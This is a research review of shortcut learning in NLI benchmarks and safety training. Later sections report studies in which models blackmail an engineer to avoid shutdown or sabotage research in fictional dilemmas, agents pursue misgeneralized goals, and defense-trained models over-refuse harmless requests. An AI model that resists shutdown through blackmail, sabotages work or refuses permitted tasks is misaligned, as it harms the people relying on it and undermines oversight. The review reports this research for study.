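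How the examples were chosen probably matters as much as their difficulty. Every test example in rounds 2 and 3 is one that a RoBERTa model got wrong after reading both sentences, so the test sets exclude cases where using the premise led RoBERTa to the right answer and keep those where it led to a wrong one. In round 1, where the writers were fooling BERT, the premise raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 24 points. XLNet, a different model trained on the same data, trailed RoBERTa by six points in round 1 but led it by two in round 2 and four in round 3. Equal accuracy with and without the premise also doesn't mean that RoBERTa ignored the premise, because the two versions may have been right on different examples.

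ANLI also contains clues to the label. The hypothesis-only model whose training data included ANLI scored 9 to 16 points above chance, which is 33%. A hypothesis-only model trained on just SNLI and MNLI scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds. The writers evidently avoided clues that models had already learned, since these no longer helped to fool them, but left new ones that a model can learn only from ANLI. Nie and colleagues suggest that contradictions may still contain more negation, but negation also marks contradiction in SNLI and MNLI, so it would have helped the model trained on just those two datasets as well.

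Training on ANLI did little to remove the older shortcuts. Nie and colleagues ran stress tests on RoBERTa trained with and without ANLI. Adding ANLI raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, which makes sense given that 38% of the round 1 examples they analysed involve numbers or quantities. Accuracy barely changed on the tests for negation (61.9% to 62.2%) and word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%), or on SNLI's Hard examples (84.5% to 84.7%).

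### What a score on selected failures means

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), an ACL 2022 paper by the researcher who led the work on SNLI, argues that absolute scores on tests made of examples that fool a model are meaningless as measures of ability, so RoBERTa's score of 44% does not show that it could hardly do inference. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero, and similar models will also do badly on that test, however capable they are.

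ANLI's third round shows how much a test set built from a model's errors can distort that model's score. Writers trying to fool RoBERTa succeeded with 8.6% of their hypotheses. On the test set built from those successes, the RoBERTa model scored 20.4%, well below chance. The score was above zero only because each attempt went to a randomly picked copy of the model, out of several trained with different random seeds.

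Bowman adds that people often disagree about NLI labels for legitimate reasons. One could therefore build a test on which a careful person scores zero by collecting only the cases where that person disagrees with the majority. The checker who chose "neutral" for the melee weapons would lose a point on such a test. One paper that Bowman criticises cites ANLI as evidence that language models ignore negation. A collection of failures cannot support that claim, because it leaves out the negated sentences that the models handled correctly.

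The data still support narrower conclusions. A confirmed error proves that a weakness exists. The error rate is more informative about ability than the test score because it also counts failed attempts to fool the model. However, it depends on the writers, who had more tries and better pay in later rounds. Bowman treats comparisons between models as a separate question. The XLNet result suggests that such comparisons are unfair to the model the writers were trying to fool, but they can be useful for later models.

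### Scores since 2020

ANLI was still hard for language models in 2024. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. None of them, including the largest at 405 billion parameters, scored above 70% on the round 3 development set, even with worked examples in the prompt.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports newer scores from November 2026. The language models in the table were given no worked examples. RoBERTa was fine-tuned, with a larger version used for ANLI. Grok 4.7, the only model in the table that reasons before answering, was tested on 400 examples from each test set.

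| Model | MNLI (%) | ANLI, mean of three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 |

These averages include the easier first round, so they cannot be compared with the 70% that Madaan and colleagues reported for round 3. On round 3 alone, OLMo 3 32B scored 56.8%, or 60.8% with five worked examples. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen3.8-27B is a mid-sized open model, so stronger current models may well do better.

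The near-tie of 2020 no longer holds. A simple word-based classifier trained on ANLI's hypotheses scores 42% to 43% in each round, more than 30 points below Qwen3.8-27B's average. ANLI also separates OLMo 3 32B and Qwen3.8-27B by 14 points, although they score within half a point of each other on MNLI.

Disputed labels may keep any model from reaching 100% accuracy. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 predictions by the largest Llama model on MNLI, looking for real mistakes, and found some ambiguity in every example. They did not repeat this for ANLI, where an expert working with Nie and colleagues had flagged only 3% to 4% of examples as ambiguous or debatable.

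### Subtracting a known shortcut

Debiasing methods leave the data as they are and change the training. A common one, product of experts, uses two models. The first is deliberately weak, so that it can learn little except the shortcut. It might see only the hypothesis, or only how many words the two sentences share. The main model sees everything, and during training its predictions are multiplied by those of the weak one:

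$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{weak}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{main}}(y' \mid x)\; p_{\text{weak}}(y' \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the sentence pair, $y$ is a label, and the sum runs over all three labels. In the usual version, the weak model is trained first and stays fixed while training adjusts the main model to fit the combined prediction to the correct labels.

Suppose that the two sentences share most of their words, and the weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each. The main model is untrained and gives each label a probability of one third, so the combined prediction is the same as the weak model's. If the correct label is entailment, its combined probability is 0.2 short of 1. The larger this shortfall, the more strongly training pushes the main model towards the correct label. Without the weak model the shortfall would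 be 0.67, so the main model learns less than usual from this example. If the correct label is neutral, the shortfall is 0.9, and the main model learns more than usual. To raise the combined probability of neutral to 0.8, the main model would have to give that label about 0.95 by itself.

The main model therefore learns mostly from what the shortcut cannot explain. At test time, the researchers discard the weak model and use $p_{\text{main}}$ alone.

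Someone still has to identify the shortcut that the weak model should learn, a step that *UNMASK* automates. GPT-4o reads MNLI examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for a sentence pair. A statistical filter keeps only the patterns that predict a label, which reduced 625 candidates to ten. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the result. If the trained classifier gives the label that the pattern predicts a lower probability on the rewritten examples, it was using the pattern.

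BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. When rewriting removed an overlap of more than half the words, the probability of "entailment" fell by 13 points on average. The test did not show that either model used the pattern most strongly tied to a label ("always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis), but this result is weak because only 27 rewrites were usable.

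Debiasing BERT with product of experts, using a weak model given only the confirmed patterns, raised its average accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap examples from 9.5% to the 54.3% reported above. The three debiased runs scored 37.4%, 50.9% and 74.7%. Accuracy on MNLI fell only slightly, from 84.6% to 83.7%. The overall HANS score implies that the debiased BERT still got about 95% of the entailed examples right, so it had not simply switched to answering "non-entailment" by default.

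But the improvement was uneven, with accuracy rising only from 1.4% to 15.3% on the non-entailed subsequence examples and from 5.3% to 29.0% on the constituent examples. Using a weak model limited to ten individual words, with no information about overlap, brought the overlap score to 40.1% in a single run, so part of the gain must come from something other than subtracting the overlap rule. The debiased BERT also stayed below chance on all three rounds of ANLI, at 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9%. By Bowman's argument, these scores are weak evidence of its ability because the writers chose the examples to defeat BERT and RoBERTa, but they do show that removing these patterns left many of the weaknesses the writers had found.

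### Whether any word should predict the label

Removing spurious correlations requires a definition of them, and Gardner, Merrill and colleagues propose a strict one in *Competency Problems* (EMNLP 2021). In a task that tests language understanding, they argue, no single word should carry any information about the label, because meaning comes from how words combine. By this definition, even "amazing" in a film review should count as spurious, since it can appear in negated or sarcastic sentences. They accept that a system built to sort reviews should use the word, but they are concerned with tests of whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

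They then show why real datasets will break this rule. Take a task with two labels and a word that ought to appear equally often with each. Suppose that people writing examples reject a fraction $r$ of those that pair the word with the second label, because the pairing does not come to mind or seems odd. For every example with the first label, $1-r$ examples with the second survive, so the first label's share among examples containing the word is

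$$p(y \mid word) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If people reject half of them, the share is two thirds instead of one half. Collecting more data from the same people does not change this share. It only reduces random noise, so smaller biases become detectable and a model can learn them.

This leads to a statistical test. If a word occurs $n$ times and a fraction $\hat{p}$ of those examples have a given label, then

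$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

measures how far the word departs from the share $p_0$ that it would have by the rule, which is one third in SNLI. Gardner and colleagues set a significance level of 0.01 and corrected for testing 28,000 words, which puts the cut-off for $z$ at about 5. A word that occurs 100 times then has to appear with one label about 57% of the time to count as an artifact. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. The PMI ranking that Gururangan and colleagues used favours strong associations, whereas this test also picks up faint ones in very common words. The words with the highest scores for "neutral" in SNLI are "for" and "to".

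Gardner and colleagues tested whether models pick up such faint associations by giving a model trained on SNLI a single word as one sentence and leaving the other empty. Words with high $z$ raised the probability of the label they were associated with by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with words with low $z$. For a model trained on RTE, the difference was 2 points. One-word inputs are so unusual that these figures may be a poor guide to how models treat ordinary sentences.

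Results on film reviews in *UNMASK* suggest that a model does not always rely on a strong correlation. Groups of words such as "amazing" and "excellent" predicted the label well. Yet when GPT-4o rewrote reviews to remove these words but keep the sentiment, BERT's predictions changed by less than one percentage point on average. Debiasing against these words did not consistently help on other review datasets.

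In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, an opinion paper in the Findings of NAACL, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing single words is not enough and that balancing everything makes the data useless. Their first example is a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set passes Gardner's rule. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

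Balancing pairs of words as well would leave nothing to learn in a task where the label depends on exactly two features, because every combination would have to appear equally often with both labels. The same happens with longer texts if every combination of words is balanced, up to the length of the longest document. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough to learn from. Their argument assumes that nobody can add longer examples, whose extra context could explain why "not good" is sometimes part of a positive review.

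They also doubt that full balance is desirable. Much of what a text conveys is unstated, and readers fill it in with defaults. Someone who asks "Who is the US president?" usually means the current president in the real world, although the answer would differ for 2019 or for a television series. A model trained on data that balanced out such defaults would have no basis for answering when the context is missing.

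This second objection applies mainly to training data. A balanced test set doesn't remove knowledge that a model learned elsewhere, and Gardner and colleagues are chiefly concerned with what a test measures. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalization. The sharpest disagreement is over whether to keep filtering training sets. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer richer contexts, models that decline to answer or ask the user when the context is insufficient, and less reliance on fine-tuning with large datasets.

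Language models can be sensitive to label clues even without fine-tuning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight models, without fine-tuning them, on new NLI examples based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions to its writers, and others avoided the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. With the full text, the models were right on 93% to 98% of the clue-free examples, so they could draw the inferences without those clues. When the researchers deleted all the nouns, every model kept more of its above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style examples (50% to 75%) than on the clue-free ones (37% to 57%). When they deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", the seven models they tested did better on the clue-free examples. The clue-free hypotheses were also longer, which may account for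 some of the difference.

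## Shortcuts in large language models and in safety training

The same problem can arise when developers train a model to behave safely. If the rule they intend and a shortcut both give the right answers on the training data, training favors neither, and developers cannot tell from a test drawn from the same source which one the model learned. In MNLI, exceptions to the lexical overlap rule are so rare that a test of 1,000 similar examples would contain 0.7 of them on average, and about half of these tests would contain none.

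In safety training, a model meant to refuse requests that would cause harm might instead learn the shortcut of refusing requests that contain alarming words. If nearly all the harmful requests in the data contain such words and nearly all the harmless ones lack them, a model that follows the shortcut will pass any test written in the same way. Its mistakes will appear only when users phrase their requests differently.

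When the data fit both rules, chance can determine which one a model learns, as it did among the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI. Earlier training can also matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model spec, which sets out how a developer wants its model to behave, before giving them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents were about different specs.

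Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that looking inside a model could one day reveal shortcuts that nobody had thought to test for. They use NLI as a case study. They also show how the same ambiguity can arise inside the model. If a translation model's training data mention only male doctors and no other men, a neuron that becomes active for "doctor" might represent the profession or the gender, and no example in those data can settle which. To find out, the researcher needs a small challenge set of sentences about female doctors or male nurses.

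### Failing at a task and pursuing the wrong goal

Alignment researchers worry most about a more specific failure called *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) studies it in agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In one environment, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and boxes scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

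*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order and could learn the order by watching an expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent followed it. The training rewards had all been correct, but they were consistent with both "follow the expert" and "visit the spheres in the right order".

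NLI studies show models failing at a task, not goal misgeneralization. One could describe BERT on HANS as competently counting shared words, and Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization resembles a classifier's use of unreliable features. They add that failures of ability and failures of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples. An NLI model gives one label to each pair of sentences and takes no series of actions that could reveal a goal.

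The two failures may need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them. Better predictions would make the agent less likely to act incompetently in a new situation, but if its scoring is biased, they would also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. GPT-4's perfect score on HANS's non-entailed overlap examples, where BERT had mostly failed, is therefore encouraging evidence about its ability but little evidence about its goals.

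### Sentence patterns that stand in for meaning

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) examined whether large language models learn to associate a subject area with a sentence pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. Such a shortcut would resemble those in HANS, and they name McCoy and colleagues' HANS paper as the closest earlier study. They presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference outside the ACL.

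They took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organizations and creative works, and wrote each type of fact in its own sentence pattern. For example, sentences about countries stated that the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 such examples. Then they tested whether the models could complete the facts, either in the usual pattern or in the pattern for another type of fact.

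The table gives accuracy in percent, first with the usual pattern and then with the other pattern. The sample questions are the paper's illustrations of each condition, not sentences from the experiment.

| Condition | Variation on "Where is Paris located?" | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Unchanged | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
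| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

The synonym condition keeps the pattern and the meaning but changes the words, so a high score shows that a model did more than memorize the training sentences. The antonym condition keeps the pattern but reverses or destroys the meaning. A model that relied on meaning should stop giving the original answer, but all three models gave it about as often as they did with synonyms. The paraphrase condition keeps the meaning but changes the pattern. Accuracy was lower than with synonyms, though the larger models did better.

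Accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% when random words filled the same pattern, so the pattern cannot be the whole shortcut. The models apparently also needed a reasonably fluent sentence.

The experiment's design also explains part of the drop with another type's pattern. Shaib and colleagues kept the sentences vague so that the wording would not reveal the subject area. But a person has a birthplace, an occupation and a native language, and a sentence that only associates the person with something does not indicate which one to name. A model that used the pattern was relying on a correlation the researchers had planted, but in training the pattern was often the only clue.

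Shaib and colleagues then tested models they had not fine-tuned. When they replaced words with synonyms in instructions for classifying the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with patterns they counted as familiar and 48% with the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, but they call this result speculative because they could not confirm that its training data included these instructions. They also counted a pattern as familiar for a given item if the model had answered that item correctly with the original wording. A model that gets an item wrong with one wording is likely to get it wrong with a nearly identical one, whatever the reason, so some gap was bound to appear.

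They also found that whether a model refuses a request can depend on the form of the sentence. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

### Answering a truthfulness test without the questions

Safety tests can contain clues to the correct label, just as NLI datasets do. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), an ACL paper, introduced 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The test became a standard measure of whether models tell the truth. In its multiple-choice version, each question has one correct answer and several wrong ones.

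In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner describes a two-part method for choosing the answer without seeing the question. One part is to eliminate any answer that would make another answer true, since only one can be correct. For example, the options for a question about whether water can be turned into wine include "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" and "Yes, water can be turned into wine". The first implies the second, so the first cannot be the only correct answer. The other part is to look for the odd one out, because the wrong answers often resemble one another.

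For each question, the rule uses whichever part leaves fewer options and guesses among them. Turner worked through 256 questions and calculated that the rule would score 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. Turner's labeling contained a logical error, so the true figure may be slightly lower. When Turner had Gemini 1.5 Pro carry out the two steps, it scored 66.6%. GPT-4, which could see the questions, had scored 60% at its release.

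The weakness came partly from a change in how people used the test. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators, explains that they wrote many of the answers as paraphrases of one another to help graders judge free-form responses. In the original multiple-choice scoring, a model assigned a probability to each answer separately. Later users showed models all the options together, which let the models compare them, so the creators released a new version.

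That version gives only two options, so neither trick works. But the wording of a single answer can still be a clue. According to *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, because denying a misconception often begins with "No". In SNLI, negation was instead a clue to contradiction because of how crowd workers wrote the contradictions.

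Turner treats these clues as shortcuts and spurious correlations but, like a partial-input baseline, the result shows only that it is possible to score well without the question, not that models do so. Turner reports that the creators investigated this and found that models given no worked examples were probably not using the clues. Scores on the old and new versions also correlate closely.

### Refusals and the cost of defense training

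Röttger, Kirk and colleagues built XSTest, presented at NAACL 2024, to measure whether models refuse safe requests that contain alarming words. The test has 250 safe requests, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe ones. Without the unsafe requests, a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score. The researchers found that some models refused many of the safe requests. They attributed this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words, which is a form of shortcut learning.

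Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, looked for a similar problem in agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as email or a calendar. Developers sometimes train these models to resist malicious instructions hidden in tool output, using defense methods such as StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign. Li and Zhao gave 97 ordinary tasks to models with and without such training and counted how often the first action was valid and how often the agent finished within ten steps.

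| Model | Defense | Valid first action (%) | Finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6 | 1.0 |

Meta SecAlign barely reduced the agent's performance, so defense training does not have to damage an agent. A wrong first action also does not always make an agent fail, since Llama-3-8B with StruQ usually got the first action wrong but still finished 80.4% of the tasks.

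Li and Zhao attribute all these failures to shortcut learning, citing Geirhos and colleagues, but their evidence is uneven. The agent takes its first action before reading any tool output, so alarming words in that output cannot have caused the early failures. With SecAlign, the models refused to act, which could be overly broad caution. With StruQ, they mostly produced malformed commands, and a loss of skill from training on data with few tool commands would explain that just as well.

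The false refusals are better evidence. Li and Zhao collected 61 pieces of harmless technical documentation that use words such as "bypass" and "override". Llama-3-8B refused none of them without a defense, 70.5% with StruQ and 24.6% with SecAlign. The defenses also lowered its refusal rate on the real attacks in the same collection, from 82.7% to 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. A model that had learned to react to certain words would both refuse harmless text and miss real attacks. But Li and Zhao chose attacks that avoid the familiar words, so these rates do not show how well the defenses work against attacks in general.

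### Training on cases like the test

When a safety test reveals a problem, the obvious fix is to train the model on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

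The researchers generated about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, with responses in which the assistant behaved well, and trained the model on them. The rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. Training on new responses in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and using almost three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

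Training data that looked quite different from the test, conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, was more successful. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well on the test as roughly 85 million tokens of test-like data, and the resulting model did best in the audits. But the change of setting was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, barely below the starting rate.

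The result resembles that of McCoy and colleagues, who added HANS-like sentences to BERT's training data and found that it still did badly on several sentence types they had held back. Kutasov and colleagues do not present their result as shortcut learning, however. They think the older safety training, which was mostly chat, left gaps where the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including stories about badly behaved AIs. One of their observations fits both explanations. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though the name should make no difference to whether sabotage is wrong.

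In December, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gave a similar assessment of Anthropic's experience. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Shortcuts could cause this, but so could gaps in the training data, and the link to shortcut research is an inference.

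Some fixes work outside the setting in which they were developed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve results on several benchmarks at once. This may have helped, because a shortcut that fits one benchmark is less likely to fit them all.

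### Old failures cited as current ones

In his ACL 2022 paper, Bowman, who also co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*, warns against a different mistake. He argues that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if new ones shared them. His main example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who added misleading sentences to passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The additions fooled the best models of the time but not people. Years later, papers were still citing this result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

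Bowman compared the best model in that study with two later ones. The scores are F1 scores, which measure how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100. The two altered versions of the test differ in how the misleading sentences were added.

| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | Altered, harder version | Altered, easier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
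| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years, the shortfall from a perfect score on the harder version halved, from 61 points to 31. XLNet still scored 20 points lower there than on the original test, but the 2017 figures were no longer a good guide to what models could do.

Such delays were common. Bowman sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021. Five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. The choice of model can reverse a conclusion. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa reached 96%. Bowman therefore asks authors who report a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to make it fail.

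Li and Zhao's agents have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the OLMo-2 models that Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned have at most 13 billion. Neither study shows how often the strongest models of late 2026 make these mistakes.

Bowman thinks that understating what models can do causes practical problems. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it understands nothing, and may ignore their accurate warnings about bias or other harms. Understatement also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems. Bowman worries, for example, that a system could learn a flawed version of its objective and act on it effectively in unfamiliar situations. People who believe that language models still fail the tests of 2017 are unlikely to plan for that.
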